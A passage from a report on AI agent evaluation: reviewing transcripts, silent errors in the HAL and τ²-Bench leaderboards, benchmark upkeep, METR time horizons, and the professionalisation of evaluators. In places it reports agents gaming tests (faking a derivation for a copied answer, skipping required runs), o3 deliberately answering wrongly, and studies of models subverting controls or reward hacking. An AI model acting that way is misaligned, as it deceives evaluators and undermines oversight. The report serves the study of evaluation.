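Seventy-five clean transcripts are therefore reasonable evidence that the fault is rarer than that. If the scan catches only half the cases, Mohl and colleagues estimate that about 120 are needed.

### Actions and written reasoning

Transcripts often include a model's written reasoning, but that reasoning may not show what caused an action. Dubois and colleagues cite research by Turpin and colleagues (2023) on such unfaithful explanations. For example, an agent could copy an answer and then write a plausible derivation of it.

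This is a smaller problem for conclusions about what the agent did, because the harness records tool calls and their results independently of the model's account of itself. In the CORE-Bench example, the record shows that the agent opened the plotting program and never ran the three programs. That would be enough to reject the pass even if the agent's reasoning had been missing.

Some cases remain uncertain. In a CVE-Bench trial, Claude Opus 4.6 used an application's secret key that appeared in neither the instructions nor any tool result, so the model had probably learned it in training. The scans did not establish whether this was a fault in the test or a fair use of public knowledge, and the human reviewer was also unsure.

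Conclusions about motives are harder to support. A transcript in which o3 writes that it should answer incorrectly on purpose is good reason to investigate, but the absence of such a sentence doesn't show that a model tried its best. A stronger test would be to change the supposed motive, for instance by removing the penalty o3 expected for doing well, and check whether the score changes.

### Publishing transcripts without leaking the answers

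A transcript of a successful trial contains a working solution, so publishing it can give later models the answer. Transcripts can also contain personal information and trade secrets. Kirgis and colleagues propose removing sensitive details and giving independent evaluators controlled access to the rest. They also want a public register of the known faults in each benchmark, which would warn readers without revealing whole solutions.

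How widely transcripts should be shared depends on the benchmark. The fixes for SWE-bench's tasks are already public, so releasing transcripts, as its leaderboard has begun to do, reveals little more. For a private benchmark such as FrontierCode, one published transcript could spoil a task that is expensive to replace. Controlled access makes more sense there, but someone other than the developer should choose the reviewers, because a developer could exclude its critics.

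## Silent errors and upkeep after release

Some faults lie in the code that starts the grader, adds up the costs and stores the results. Liu (2026), in *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, looked for such faults in two carefully maintained leaderboards, the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) and the one for τ²-Bench. Liu recomputed scores and costs from files the maintainers had published, without running agents or calling models. The audit found four errors, which nobody could have noticed from the scores alone because the numbers were all believable.

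### Trials that never reached the grader

HAL ran nine models on τ-bench's airline tasks in two scaffolds, the benchmark-specific Tool-Calling scaffold and HAL's own general-purpose scaffold, the Generalist. On the 41 tasks whose answer key includes a database lookup or change, the Generalist scored 13 points lower than Tool-Calling. A reader would probably conclude that general-purpose agents do worse on specialised work.

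τ-bench compares the database with the answer key only when the conversation formally ends, which happens when the agent transfers the customer to a human or the simulated customer sends a stop marker. That is a sensible rule, because a grader that ran earlier would judge unfinished work. But the Generalist works until it considers the job done, sends one closing message and exits. The simulated customer usually doesn't answer that message with the stop marker, so the grader never runs, and the harness records a score of zero.

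The grader ran on 98% of the Tool-Calling agent's trials and 51% of the Generalist agent's. Liu graded the remaining trials by replaying each agent's actions on a clean database and applying τ-bench's own rule. The Generalist's accuracy rose from 30% to 43%, and the two agents, previously 13 points apart, were tied.

Most of the gain came from tasks that only require looking something up. τ-bench passes those whenever the database is unchanged, so an agent that did nothing would pass many of them. Tool-Calling benefits from the same rule, which makes the comparison fair, but the 43% isn't good evidence of how much work the Generalist did. The more informative tasks are those that require a change to the database. The Generalist's accuracy on them rose from 28% to 33%, and in all 23 of the newly passed trials it had made the required change itself.

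The tie is also an average of results that differ widely between models. After re-grading, the Generalist was 11 points ahead with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 11 points behind with o3. It still trailed with seven of the nine models, but by 3 points or less with five of those seven. It had only 40 to 82 trials per model, too few to be confident that most of these gaps are real.

### Costs counted twice

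When a scaffold calls the model through a wrapper library, HAL's logging software makes one entry for the wrapper and another, nested inside it, for the call to the model's provider. Both entries contain the same response and token count. HAL's code added up all the entries, so it counted the tokens from these calls twice.

The reported cost was exactly double in 70 of the 134 runs with logs and correct in 46. Whether calls were nested depended on the scaffold and the provider, so the error changed the agents' relative costs. HAL reported $149.98 for Claude Opus 4.1 at high reasoning effort in the Tool-Calling scaffold, and the correct figure is $74.99. Princeton University's leaderboard page, *TAU-bench Airline*, also lists the model without the high setting at $69.78, apparently in the same scaffold. If that figure is correct, high effort added about 7% to the cost, although the listed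 costs make it look as if the cost more than doubled.

HAL's best-known cost comparison, in which one web agent cost nine times as much as another, is also uncertain. Liu didn't check that benchmark, but HAL has since put a warning about double counting on every benchmark page. If one of the two costs is double the true figure and the other is correct, the real ratio is about 5 or about 18.

### The grader's actions in the agent's record

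τ-bench's grader replays the answer key with the same code that carried out the agent's actions, which is the most faithful way to build the target database. But this code also adds each action to a list, and HAL saved the list as the record of what the agent had done. Liu compared the lists with the tool calls in the models' raw output and found the grader's actions in 68% of 2,334 airline records. In 58 records, the agent had made no tool call at all, yet the list showed a complete correct solution.

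Counting an agent's steps from these records gives the wrong number, and training a model on them partly trains it on the answer key. Cutting off the end of each record doesn't fully solve the problem, because in some Generalist trials the harness recorded the agent's closing message after the grader had run, which left the grader's actions in the middle. Liu missed 73 such trials in the first version of the audit and posted a correction in November.

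### Old trials under a new grader

Re-grading lets maintainers fix a grader without paying to run every agent again. τ²-Bench provides a command for it, and Liu used it to grade stored trials with several versions of the benchmark.

Version 1.0.1 fixed the grading of a set of banking tasks. The maintainers warned that scores from before and after the fix weren't comparable, and published both sets. In Liu's re-grading, no pass became a failure. Although the fix was handled well, it still moved Gemini 3 Flash from ninth place to a tie for fifth among 17 entries.

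Version 1.0.0 changed the grading criteria for 14 of the 50 airline tasks. Its release notes listed the fixes but did not warn about comparing scores across versions. When Liu applied the new criteria to 800 older trials, 77 verdicts changed, some from pass to fail and others from fail to pass. One model lost 7 points, and GPT-4.1 mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet swapped places in the ranking.

The largest error affected the telephone company tasks. Some stored trials used a solo mode, in which the agent works without a simulated customer. The re-grading command identified solo trials by the agent's name, but didn't include the name of a closely related solo agent. It therefore rebuilt the environment for that agent's trials without the customer's tools, and every replayed call to those tools failed. The maintainers had recently made replays lenient so that old files would still work after a tool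 changed, so the command printed warnings and still reported a score. Four scores fell by 59 to 82 points, one of them from 99% to 17%.

### Checks and corrections

Liu proposes five measures, most of which need only a few lines of code:

| Measure | Error it addresses |
|---|---|
| Publish the share of trials that reached the grader | The Generalist's 30% would have appeared next to "51% graded" |
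| Add up costs from top-level calls only, and publish the ratio of the all-calls total to this one | A ratio of exactly 2 would have revealed the double counting |
| Label each recorded action as the agent's, the simulated user's or the grader's | Readers could have filtered out the grader's actions |
| Name the grader version beside each score, list every verdict that a re-grading changes, and stop if too many replayed calls fail | Readers would have seen the changes to the airline scores, and the telephone company re-grading would have stopped |
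| Store a list of known errors inside the dataset | Corrections would reach people who download the records and never see the website |

A reader can tell from the share of graded trials that a score is unreliable, but not how far off it is, since the ungraded trials could all be real failures. Reporting that share would still have helped with HAL, which included ungraded trials in its score and counted them as failures. The "drops manifest" in Rollout Cards might not have helped, because it lists trials left out of a score.

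Liu reported the three HAL errors on 3 September 2026. Within five weeks, the maintainers had reproduced all three and added notes to the leaderboard. In the notes, they explain that the costs are too high by varying amounts, that the Generalist's airline scores are a lower bound, and that users should remove the answer key's actions from the records. The maintainers responded quickly, but they had not changed the published numbers by 3 November. By then nobody had answered Liu's report to τ²-Bench, and a volunteer's fix for the solo-mode error was still waiting for approval.

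An audit of two leaderboards can't show how common such errors are. Liu expects more of them because the causes are ordinary. For example, every interactive benchmark needs a rule for when to grade, and new scaffolds keep ending conversations in new ways. That is a good reason to check other leaderboards. The errors in the audit affected the finer comparisons between scaffolds, costs and neighbouring ranks, but they didn't change which generation of models was stronger.

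Several of HAL's authors also contributed to *Emerging trends in AI agent evaluation*, an October 2026 survey by Felix Chen, Stephan Rabanser and colleagues. According to Liu, the survey warns that a widely used framework concentrates the influence of its default metrics, and it recommends version control for every component of a benchmark. HAL illustrates the warning, because a single mistake in its shared code affected several benchmarks at once.

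### Reuse, re-grade or rerun

Someone has to keep repairing a benchmark after its release. Users report a fault, and the maintainers fix it, update the old results and publish the difference. They also replace tasks that have become too easy, and eventually they may retire the whole benchmark.

Many known faults go unfixed. Terminal-Bench's *Continuous Benchmarks* attributes this partly to incentives. Benchmark builders want AI companies to adopt their work and don't like to advertise its flaws, while users want to compare models without sorting through several versions. Modern tasks are also large, which makes faults more likely. A typical task in Terminal-Bench 3.0 has 20 files and 4,000 lines of code.

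Terminal-Bench now uses version numbers that tell users what to do with old trials. For version 4.0, released in August 2026, Terminal-Bench gives these rules:

| Number that increases | What changed | What to do with old trials |
|---|---|---|
| First (3.0.0 to 4.0.0) | What the agent meets, such as tasks, instructions, tools or memory | Rerun |
| Second (4.0.0 to 4.1.0) | The grader | Re-grade |
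| Third (4.0.0 to 4.0.1) | Documentation and similar details | Reuse |

Each task has its own version number, so Harbor can identify which trials an update affects and leave the rest unchanged. Since version 3.0, Terminal-Bench has copied the agent's files out of its container and graded them in a separate one, so the files remain available for re-grading.

Two of the rules are debatable. Terminal-Bench puts closing a loophole in the grader under "re-grade", although rerunning is fairer to agents that could have passed honestly. It also puts pinning a software package to one version under "reuse", but earlier agents may have used different versions if the package had been changing.

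Before Terminal-Bench accepts a change to a task, the reference solution must get full marks, an agent that does nothing must get none, and an agent told to cheat must fail. Maintainers could add similar controls for re-grading code by keeping a few stored trials from each mode, with verdicts they trust, and re-grading them whenever the code changes. Re-grading a solo trial from the unrecognised agent would have exposed τ²-Bench's error before the release.

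### How three benchmarks handled new versions

τ²-Bench, Terminal-Bench and METR's suite for measuring time horizons have all changed substantially in 2026:

| Benchmark | What changed | Old results | How readers can compare versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-Bench | Corrected tasks and graders, new banking tasks | Re-graded for banking; a separate tab since version 2.0.0 | Scores before and after the banking repair |
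| Terminal-Bench | 28 tasks repaired in version 2.1, then a new set in 3.0 and a revision in 4.0 | Each leaderboard belongs to one version | Scores of the same agents on 2.0 and 2.1 |
| METR's suite | 228 tasks instead of 170, and new software to run them | Both sets of estimates remain public | Some models run on the same tasks with both systems |

Outsiders found many of the faults. Sierra, which created τ²-Bench, based its corrections to the airline, retail and telecom tasks largely on an audit by Amazon and on fixes submitted by users, including Anthropic. The Terminal-Bench team credits Z.AI, which develops the GLM models, with work that contributed to fixes for 11 of the 28 tasks repaired in Terminal-Bench 2.1. AI companies have the expertise and a strong motive to find tests that wrongly fail their models, but much less reason to report tests that wrongly pass them. Benchmarks that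 rely on user reports may therefore correct false failures faster than false passes.

The Terminal-Bench repairs also show how quickly an environment can decay. Nine tasks had broken because something they downloaded from the internet had changed since release, and eight provided too few resources for at least one valid approach. Another task called for a query in PostgreSQL, a database system, but its tests were written for a different dialect, Spark SQL. Scores rose by up to 12 points after the repairs, but Buchanan and colleagues found that the ranking of 19 agents hardly changed, with a correlation of 0.958 between the old and new orders. A buyer could usually have relied on the original ranking to choose an agent, but would have been misled by the original scores about how often it succeeds.

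METR made the most careful comparison. An agent's *time horizon* is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, that it has a 50% chance of completing. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) introduced new tasks and moved the evaluations from METR's own software to Inspect. To separate the two effects, METR ran five models on the old tasks in both systems. In Inspect, Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon rose from 122 to 164 minutes and o3's fell from 94 to 78. Both changes are sizeable but well within the uncertainty of the estimates. When METR compared results task by task, two of the five models, GPT-4o and o3, did significantly better in the old system.

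METR re-estimated only 14 of its 33 models, partly because some were no longer available, so the others have scores only on the old version. The new tasks also shortened the estimated doubling time for horizons since 2023, from 165 days to 131. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. A new version can change the estimated speed of progress even when most individual estimates stay within their old margins of error.

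Repairs don't automatically reach copies of a benchmark. The UK AI Security Institute's catalogue, Inspect Evals, has its own separately numbered version of τ²-Bench, and warns that its banking results aren't directly comparable with the official leaderboard. On the airline tasks, Inspect Evals reports 58.0% for GPT-5, compared with 62.5% on the leaderboard. The standard error is 7 points, so the gap could be chance, but the two evaluations also use different limits on conversation length.

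### When tasks become too easy

A benchmark is *saturated* when the best agents pass nearly all of it. *Terminal-Bench* (2026) reported scores below 65% on the then-new Terminal-Bench 2.0. By the release of version 3.0 the following year, Claude Fable 5 scored 83.8% on the repaired version 2.1, and the Terminal-Bench team wanted harder tasks. Fable 5 scored 33.8% on version 3.0. Its lead over Claude Opus 4.8 grew from 4.9 points on 2.1 to 12.7 on 3.0, so the harder tasks separated the two models better.

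Maintainers can also replace tasks one at a time. In Terminal-Bench, a task counts as saturated when every model in the latest generation passes it in five out of five trials. Version 4.0 dropped two tasks for that reason, two because models refused them, two because their solutions were public and two because of other unresolved problems. Dropping easy tasks lowers every agent's score slightly, even though no agent has got worse. Dropping tasks that models refuse is harder to justify if users might make similar requests.

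One part of a benchmark can be saturated when another is not. Stanford AIMS Lab's *tau2-bench*, an entry in a database of test results, lists the airline, retail and telecom tasks as saturated. Sierra reported a best score of about 25% at launch on the banking tasks, which require agents to find the right policy among 698 documents. Retiring all of τ²-Bench because its older tasks are too easy would waste the newer banking tasks.

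METR's time horizons become unstable before agents reach 100%. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the calculation fits a logistic curve to each agent's results. With task length on a logarithmic scale, the curve is

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where $t$ is the time a human expert needs, $h$ is the agent's time horizon and $\beta$ is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose an agent passes 80% of eight-hour tasks and the suite has almost nothing longer. The data then can't show where success falls to 50%, so $h$ depends on the estimate of $\beta$. It is about 20 hours if $\beta$ is 1.5, 32 hours if $\beta$ is 1, and 81 hours if $\beta$ is 0.6.

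Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon as about 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Small choices in the analysis matter more at horizons this long. METR (2026), in a post on its modelling assumptions, reports that correcting a mistake in its curve fitting in March lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% and earlier models' by less. In May, METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

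Longer tasks are the obvious remedy, but they are expensive to calibrate. METR had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and had to estimate the rest. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published a further update in November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes much longer and more open-ended tasks. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of them useful. Such tasks leave models plenty of room to improve, but replacing programmed checks with staff opinion makes the results harder for others to reproduce.

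### Who does the upkeep

Princeton University's *HAL* declares CORE-Bench solved, and HAL's maintainers stopped adding new models so they could work on reliability. They archived the code in July 2026, which normally means nobody will change it again. When Liu reported the errors two months later, they confirmed them and added notes, but as of early November they hadn't recalculated the scores or costs.

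HAL lacks someone whose job includes the corrections, and university researchers usually get more credit for a new benchmark than for repairing an old one. Computing costs don't explain the delay. HAL's page lists 26 results for the airline tasks, with a total cost of about $1,250, and some of the listed costs are double the true figure. The corrections require only the stored logs, and Liu re-graded the trials without calling a model.

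Staff time also limits METR, which needs at least one to two weeks to evaluate a model, partly because its systems break and people have to review suspected exploits. It skips some models altogether. Terminal-Bench has more than 100 contributors, but four AI developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Z.AI and SpaceX AI) help pay for its leaderboard runs. Discussing every repair openly reduces the risk of favouritism, but it can't rule out subtler influence, such as on which tasks the maintainers add next.

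A benchmark that no longer accepts new models can still be useful if its maintainers clearly say it is closed and keep correcting it. HAL's newer reliability pages do part of this for τ-bench. On its page for the original airline tasks, Princeton University warns that 24 of the 50 have known faults. It reports separate results for the other 26 and uses those in its overall scores. Readers can still find the original results but are less likely to mistake them for the best available ones.

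### Openness and secrecy

Liu could do the audit only because HAL and τ²-Bench had published their code and records. HAL's release was unusually complete. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* reports that it included logs covering 2.5 billion tokens of model calls. Even so, Liu reported the errors about eleven months after HAL's paper appeared. Published records let outsiders find errors, but someone still has to examine them, and rerunning the published code would have reproduced the same mistakes. Automated audits may help. Mohl and colleagues cite one that used an AI agent to examine 168 benchmarks.

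Because published records can leak answers to future models, HAL encrypts its records but publishes the script that decrypts them. This stops automated collection of the records as training data while still letting anyone check the results, but someone could still decrypt the records and post them elsewhere. Terminal-Bench publishes its tasks unencrypted and tells agents not to search for solutions, an instruction it calls "surprisingly effective". It still had to remove two tasks whose solutions had become public.

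METR keeps its tasks private but publishes its results for each task and its analysis code, so outsiders can check the calculation but not the tasks. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) used these data to test how much the results depend on METR's estimates of human times. Counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47%, while the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The data needed to test for one possible bias weren't public. If stronger experts attempted the harder tasks, those tasks would appear shorter than they are, and the doubling time could be wrong too.

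Many checks don't require publishing any answers. A developer with secret tasks can still report what share of trials reached the grader, what each top-level call cost and which version of the grader produced each score. That information would have exposed the Generalist's missing grades and HAL's doubled costs without revealing any tasks. But Liu needed the agents' full records to find the grader's actions in them, and a private benchmark could show such records only to auditors with controlled access. Once the maintainers permanently retire a task, they have little reason to keep its records secret, and publishing them would let anyone check the scores the task helped produce.

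## Whether agent evaluation is becoming a profession

HAL's maintainers confirmed the errors in their leaderboard but didn't recalculate the scores, apparently because corrections were nobody's job. An auditor who learned that a company's published accounts were wrong would have a duty to act, and could lose their licence for failing to. AI evaluators have no such duty, though journalists have begun to describe them as "a new class of professionals", as CalMatters did in *‘Evaluators’ Are Supposed to Keep AI From Killing Us All. No Pressure* (2026), republished by Lost Coast Outpost.

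The sociologist Harold Wilensky proposed a well-known test for professions in *The Professionalization of Everyone?* (1964). He compared the histories of 18 occupations and found that the established professions had mostly developed in the same order. People start doing the work full time, then set up training, form associations, seek legal protection and adopt a formal code of ethics. The work also has to rest on systematic knowledge that takes long training to acquire. Legal protection may only reserve a title for people with a certificate, or it may forbid anyone else to do the work. This gives seven criteria: full-time work, a body of knowledge, training, associations, certification, a code of conduct, and control over who may practise.

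Wilensky doubted that many new occupations would meet all the criteria for a profession. Andrew Abbott's *The System of Professions* (1988) adds that occupations compete for work. Evaluators could have an association and a code of ethics but still not control their field if product managers, programmers or AI agents can do the same job well enough.

### The people who evaluate agents

At least seven groups do this work:

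| Group | Examples | Typical work |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation teams in AI companies | Anthropic's evaluation teams | Run the shared infrastructure |
| Product teams | Descript, Bolt | Decide what counts as success for their own agent |
| Independent evaluators | METR, Apollo Research, Transluce | Test leading models and investigate incidents |
| Government institutes | AISI, CAISI | Test for dangerous abilities and write guidance |
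| Academic groups | Princeton's SAgE group, which built HAL | Study evaluation methods |
| Leaderboard companies | Vals AI, Artificial Analysis | Publish comparisons of models |
| Outside experts | Maintainers who wrote FrontierCode's tasks | Write tasks and rubrics, and judge results |

Some people evaluate agents full time. METR describes itself as a nonprofit that studies the most advanced agents to learn whether developers are on track to lose control of them. Many others evaluate agents as part of another job. At Descript, which makes video-editing software, the product team wrote the criteria for the model graders, and people recalibrate those graders from time to time. Bolt, whose agent builds apps, built its evaluation system in three months, after the agent was already in wide use, according to Anthropic. A maintainer who spends 40 hours on a FrontierCode task still works as a software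 developer.

Official statistics don't count AI evaluators or record their pay. The US government's occupational classification, last revised in 2018, has codes for accountants and auditors and for software testers, but none for AI evaluators. The number of organisations gives a rough idea of the occupation's size. The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of independent evaluators, has twelve members. In 2025, MLCommons co-hosted a summit on evaluating agents' reliability, which 34 organisations attended (MLCommons, 2025). These groups overlap, and some of the 34 probably do little evaluation themselves, so there seem to be dozens of specialist organisations.

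People also move between these organizations, as they do in an established field. Bak-Coleman (2026) notes in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* that a METR board member was previously a founding adviser to Transluce, and that the head of another evaluator used to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics. Transluce's head of governance was once acting director of CAISI. This is normal in a small occupation, but it means evaluators often assess the work of former colleagues or possible employers.

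### A shared body of knowledge

Paskov, Berglund and colleagues wrote in *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce* (2024) that no standards existed to promote the quality of evaluations of general-purpose AI. Several now exist, and much of the knowledge in them comes from older fields. Kirgis and colleagues distinguish between whether a score reflects ability and whether that ability carries over to real work, a distinction that comes from a 1963 text on experiments. Error bars come from statistics and containers from software engineering. Evaluators have added knowledge of how these methods go wrong with agents, for example when a scaffold ends a conversation in a way that keeps the grader from running.

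Institutions have begun to write this down together. The paper by Kirgis and colleagues has authors from Princeton, AISI, Transluce, Apollo Research and Meridian Labs. UK AISI's *Autonomous Systems Evaluation Standard* requires contributors to test any graders they write, run the evaluation on a leading model, and check the logs by hand for faults. They must also show that a model or a person can complete at least one sample, or one from each category if there are several. This last requirement is weak, because an evaluation with 50 samples in one category could meet it even if 49 were broken.

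The guide with the broadest government backing, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), does not cover agent evaluations, building new evaluations or interpreting results, which are the parts of the work where an evaluator needs the most judgement. It comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the European Union, the United Kingdom and the United States. The guide is meant for outside evaluators and builds on NIST AI 800-2, a draft American guide to automated benchmark evaluations. It advises evaluators to define what they want to measure before choosing a benchmark, inspect the test items, and check automated grades against human ones on a representative sample.

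For agents, the Network refers readers to NIST AI 800-2, METR's protocol, and the papers by Zhu and colleagues and by Rabanser and colleagues. Even this more specialised guidance is incomplete, because an evaluator who followed Zhu and colleagues' checklist in 2025 could still have approved τ-bench's faulty airline tasks.

Training is informal. No law or employer group requires a course or an examination, and people learn from guides, papers, open-source code and colleagues. Princeton University's *SAgE* lists a workshop on useful and reliable agents that over 600 people attended, so there is demand for instruction, but attending a workshop doesn't establish competence.

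### Certificates for people and for organisations

Several existing certificates are related to agent evaluation but don't cover it. In 2025 ISACA, an association for people who audit computer systems, launched a certificate in AI auditing for people who already have an auditing qualification. It mostly covers governance, risk and audit methods. The international standard ISO/IEC 42006, also from 2025, sets requirements for bodies that certify companies' AI management systems. That certification is about how a company manages its AI projects, so a certified company could still publish a score from a broken grader.

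Health care has gone further. The *CHAI Assurance Resource Certification Manual* (Hill, 2025) describes how the Coalition for Health AI certifies organisations that assess medical AI. The coalition has registered "Assurance Service Provider" as a trademark and lets only certified laboratories use it, which gives them Wilensky's weak form of protection without a law.

Like CHAI's scheme, most of the new arrangements certify organisations. iTeh Standards' *Artificial Intelligence Conformity Assessment* summarises a European report that relies on the ISO standards for testing laboratories, inspectors and certification bodies. Certifying organisations may suit agent evaluation better than licensing individuals. A trustworthy result depends on secure computers, stored transcripts and a second person who checks the grader, and one person's certificate guarantees none of these. But if the field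 develops this way, it will look more like laboratory testing than medicine or law, where individuals answer for their own work.

### The AI Evaluator Forum and its rules

According to its *Governance* page, Transluce founded and chairs the AI Evaluator Forum. The Forum published its first standard, AEF-1, in December 2025. AEF-1 sets minimum conditions for calling an evaluation independent and includes a checklist for evaluators to fill in and publish. METR, Transluce and SecureBio, which works on biological risks, were early adopters. Speakers at the launch event, Transluce's *AI Evaluator Forum* in San Diego, included a co-founder of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which promotes outside audits of leading AI companies.

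In September 2026 the Forum published an open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), about outside evaluators who work inside AI companies. It lists five conditions:

- Evaluators should be independent and keep control of what they write.
- Companies should admit several evaluators with different expertise and let them disagree in public.
- Evaluators should be able to publish their findings and the terms of their access, after only limited redaction.
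- Companies shouldn't retaliate over unflattering results, and funding should continue after them.
- Evaluators should get the access that senior employees doing similar work have.

The chief executives of Vals AI and Artificial Analysis signed too, so the letter has support beyond the safety organisations.

AEF-1 is the nearest thing the occupation has to a code of conduct, and it has serious gaps. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) compares it with the rules for medical research. The checklist covers staff who work for the developer or a competitor during the evaluation, but not someone who left the company last month or has a job offer from it. The scientific journal *PNAS* treats interests from the previous 48 months as relevant.

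Bak-Coleman gives two real examples. A member of a team that assessed Anthropic before its stock market listing was discussing a job with the company, but the checklist correctly recorded "No" for simultaneous employment. METR disclosed the job discussions itself, which was more than the checklist required. In the other example, someone who had recently left OpenAI for METR worked on a report that covered OpenAI, and the report's checklist didn't mention the move. Neither example shows that anyone changed a finding, but outsiders usually can't tell whether someone did, which is why conflict-of-interest rules exist.

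AEF-1 also bars the developer under test from controlling the evaluator, but doesn't expressly bar the developer's competitors from doing so. Goodfire, one of OpenAI's new outside assessors, received an investment from Anthropic in 2025. If Anthropic still holds the stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but would let Goodfire keep assessing OpenAI. There is no public evidence that Anthropic controls Goodfire, and a small disclosed stake may be harmless. The American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology are stricter about similar ties. Their panel members can discuss a product that competes with one made by a company they have ties to, but can't vote on the recommendations it affects.

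The Forum could close many of these gaps by adding a few questions to the checklist. Enforcement is harder because Transluce chairs the body that wrote the rules and is also one of the evaluators subject to them. Established professions have the same problem, and many deal with it by giving a regulator or a separate disciplinary board the power to remove members.

### Laws on who may evaluate

California has come closest to restricting who may do this work. Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on 9 September 2026 (Xinhua, *California enacts new AI auditing laws*, 2026). One sets criteria for designating independent verification organisations, which assess AI systems. The other requires a state registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029, and from that date only registered auditors may carry out a "covered AI audit". OpenAI supported both laws. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association,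 opposed them because national and international standards were still developing.

A covered audit assesses the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. Presumably, a company could still test its own support agent, a university could still run a leaderboard, and a researcher could still re-grade old trials. California will therefore restrict one kind of work that evaluators do, but leave most agent evaluation open to anyone. That is probably sensible, because outsiders such as Liu found errors that a leaderboard's own specialists had missed, and a broad licensing rule could have kept them out.

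The European Union is deciding how to judge evaluators, though it has no register of them. Under a voluntary code of practice from 2025, outside evaluators should normally take part in the evaluations that the AI Act requires. There are exceptions, including for developers that search for qualified, independent evaluators but can't appoint any.

In July 2026 the EU's AI Office proposed a system for scoring evaluators on qualification and independence, and experts from 19 organisations discussed it at a workshop. According to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, evaluators should have expertise in the relevant field and skill in evaluation, and be free from the developer's managerial, financial or operational influence. Participants asked for clearer criteria on financial independence. If the AI Office sets the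 standard so high that few evaluators qualify, more developers could truthfully report that they found none and use the exception in the code.

### Access and payment

An independent evaluator needs access that only the developer can give. California assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan told CalMatters that evaluators admit they are careful because "we want them to let us back in". *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) cites research showing that developers decide who gets access and in what form, and that researchers who probe models risk losing access or facing legal threats. It also cites evidence that the field is concentrated in well-resourced places and that evaluators from the Global South are underrepresented.

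In November 2026, OpenAI began a trial giving Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce closer access. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will work within OpenAI for four months, under agreed limits on access. They will examine whether models try to subvert the controls on themselves or their successors. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week stay to review OpenAI's own alignment evaluations, including how well they detect deception and reward hacking. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the pilot appears much more restrictive than the "employee level" access OpenAI's chief executive had spoken of.

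The pilot's rules cover some of what AEF-1 leaves out. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes protocols for conflict disclosures, cool-off periods, disputes and publication. Apollo Research also secured the right to publicly describe the conditions it worked under. This matters because readers of a reassuring report need to know what the evaluators couldn't see. But OpenAI agreed to these terms voluntarily and could offer worse ones next time.

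Transluce's assignment resembles a financial audit. The AI company produces the evaluations, as it would its own accounts, and Transluce checks them. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) recommends a similar arrangement, in which the developer makes specific safety claims and the evaluator tries to verify or refute them. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an association of AI companies, also describes outside assessments as a complement to internal ones.

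Financial auditors are paid by the companies they audit, so payment by the client doesn't in itself rule out a profession. In the United States, several rules limit the client's influence:

- Public companies must have an audit. A company can dismiss its auditor but has to hire another.
- A committee of independent board members hires the auditor, so the managers whose figures are under review don't.
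- The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board inspects audit firms. Its money comes mainly from fees on listed companies.
- An auditor who is considering a job with the client must report it and leave the audit team.

AI evaluators have no general equivalent of these protections. The first is probably the most important, because without it a developer that dislikes an evaluator can often choose to have none, and an evaluator who reports bad results may lose the work without anyone else getting it. Auditors also check accounts against rules that apply to every company, whereas two evaluators can reasonably choose different tasks and graders for the same agent.

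Financial auditing also shows that a licence and a code aren't enough. Arthur Andersen had both when it approved Enron's misleading accounts. In 2000 Enron paid the firm about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other services. Congress created the oversight board and most of the rules above after Enron collapsed. The Evaluator Forum's letter addresses the same conflict of interest, stating that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess.

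Under some proposals, developers would no longer pay their evaluators directly. Tech Policy Press published a plan for AI companies to pay into a common fund, on the grounds that philanthropy is too small and unpredictable. The companies' own association would start the fund, so evaluators would depend less on any one company but still on the industry. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a separate body to accredit and fund evaluators. It argues that safety claims now rely entirely on evaluations by the companies themselves or by assessors they choose. This is a slight overstatement, since AISI and CAISI are government bodies, though they too usually need a developer's cooperation to test a model before release.

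Philanthropic funding can also create conflicts of interest. Bak-Coleman objects that AEF-1 lets an evaluator's donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. Foundations and the university fund Princeton's group, and OpenAI and Google give it free use of their models. An academic group that runs thousands of trials needs this free access, which creates a much weaker conflict than a job offer does. The group discloses the access, so readers can judge the conflict for themselves.

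### Specialists or everyone

The case for specialists begins with how hard the errors are to notice. A doubled cost or an ungraded trial looks like any other number, and a product team that runs an evaluation twice a year may never learn what to check. Mistakes can also hurt outsiders, as they did when AISI left internet access on during a cyber test. That is a good reason to require training and safeguards for dangerous tests, whoever runs them. (AISI has some of the most experienced evaluators in the world, so expertise alone didn't prevent the incident.)

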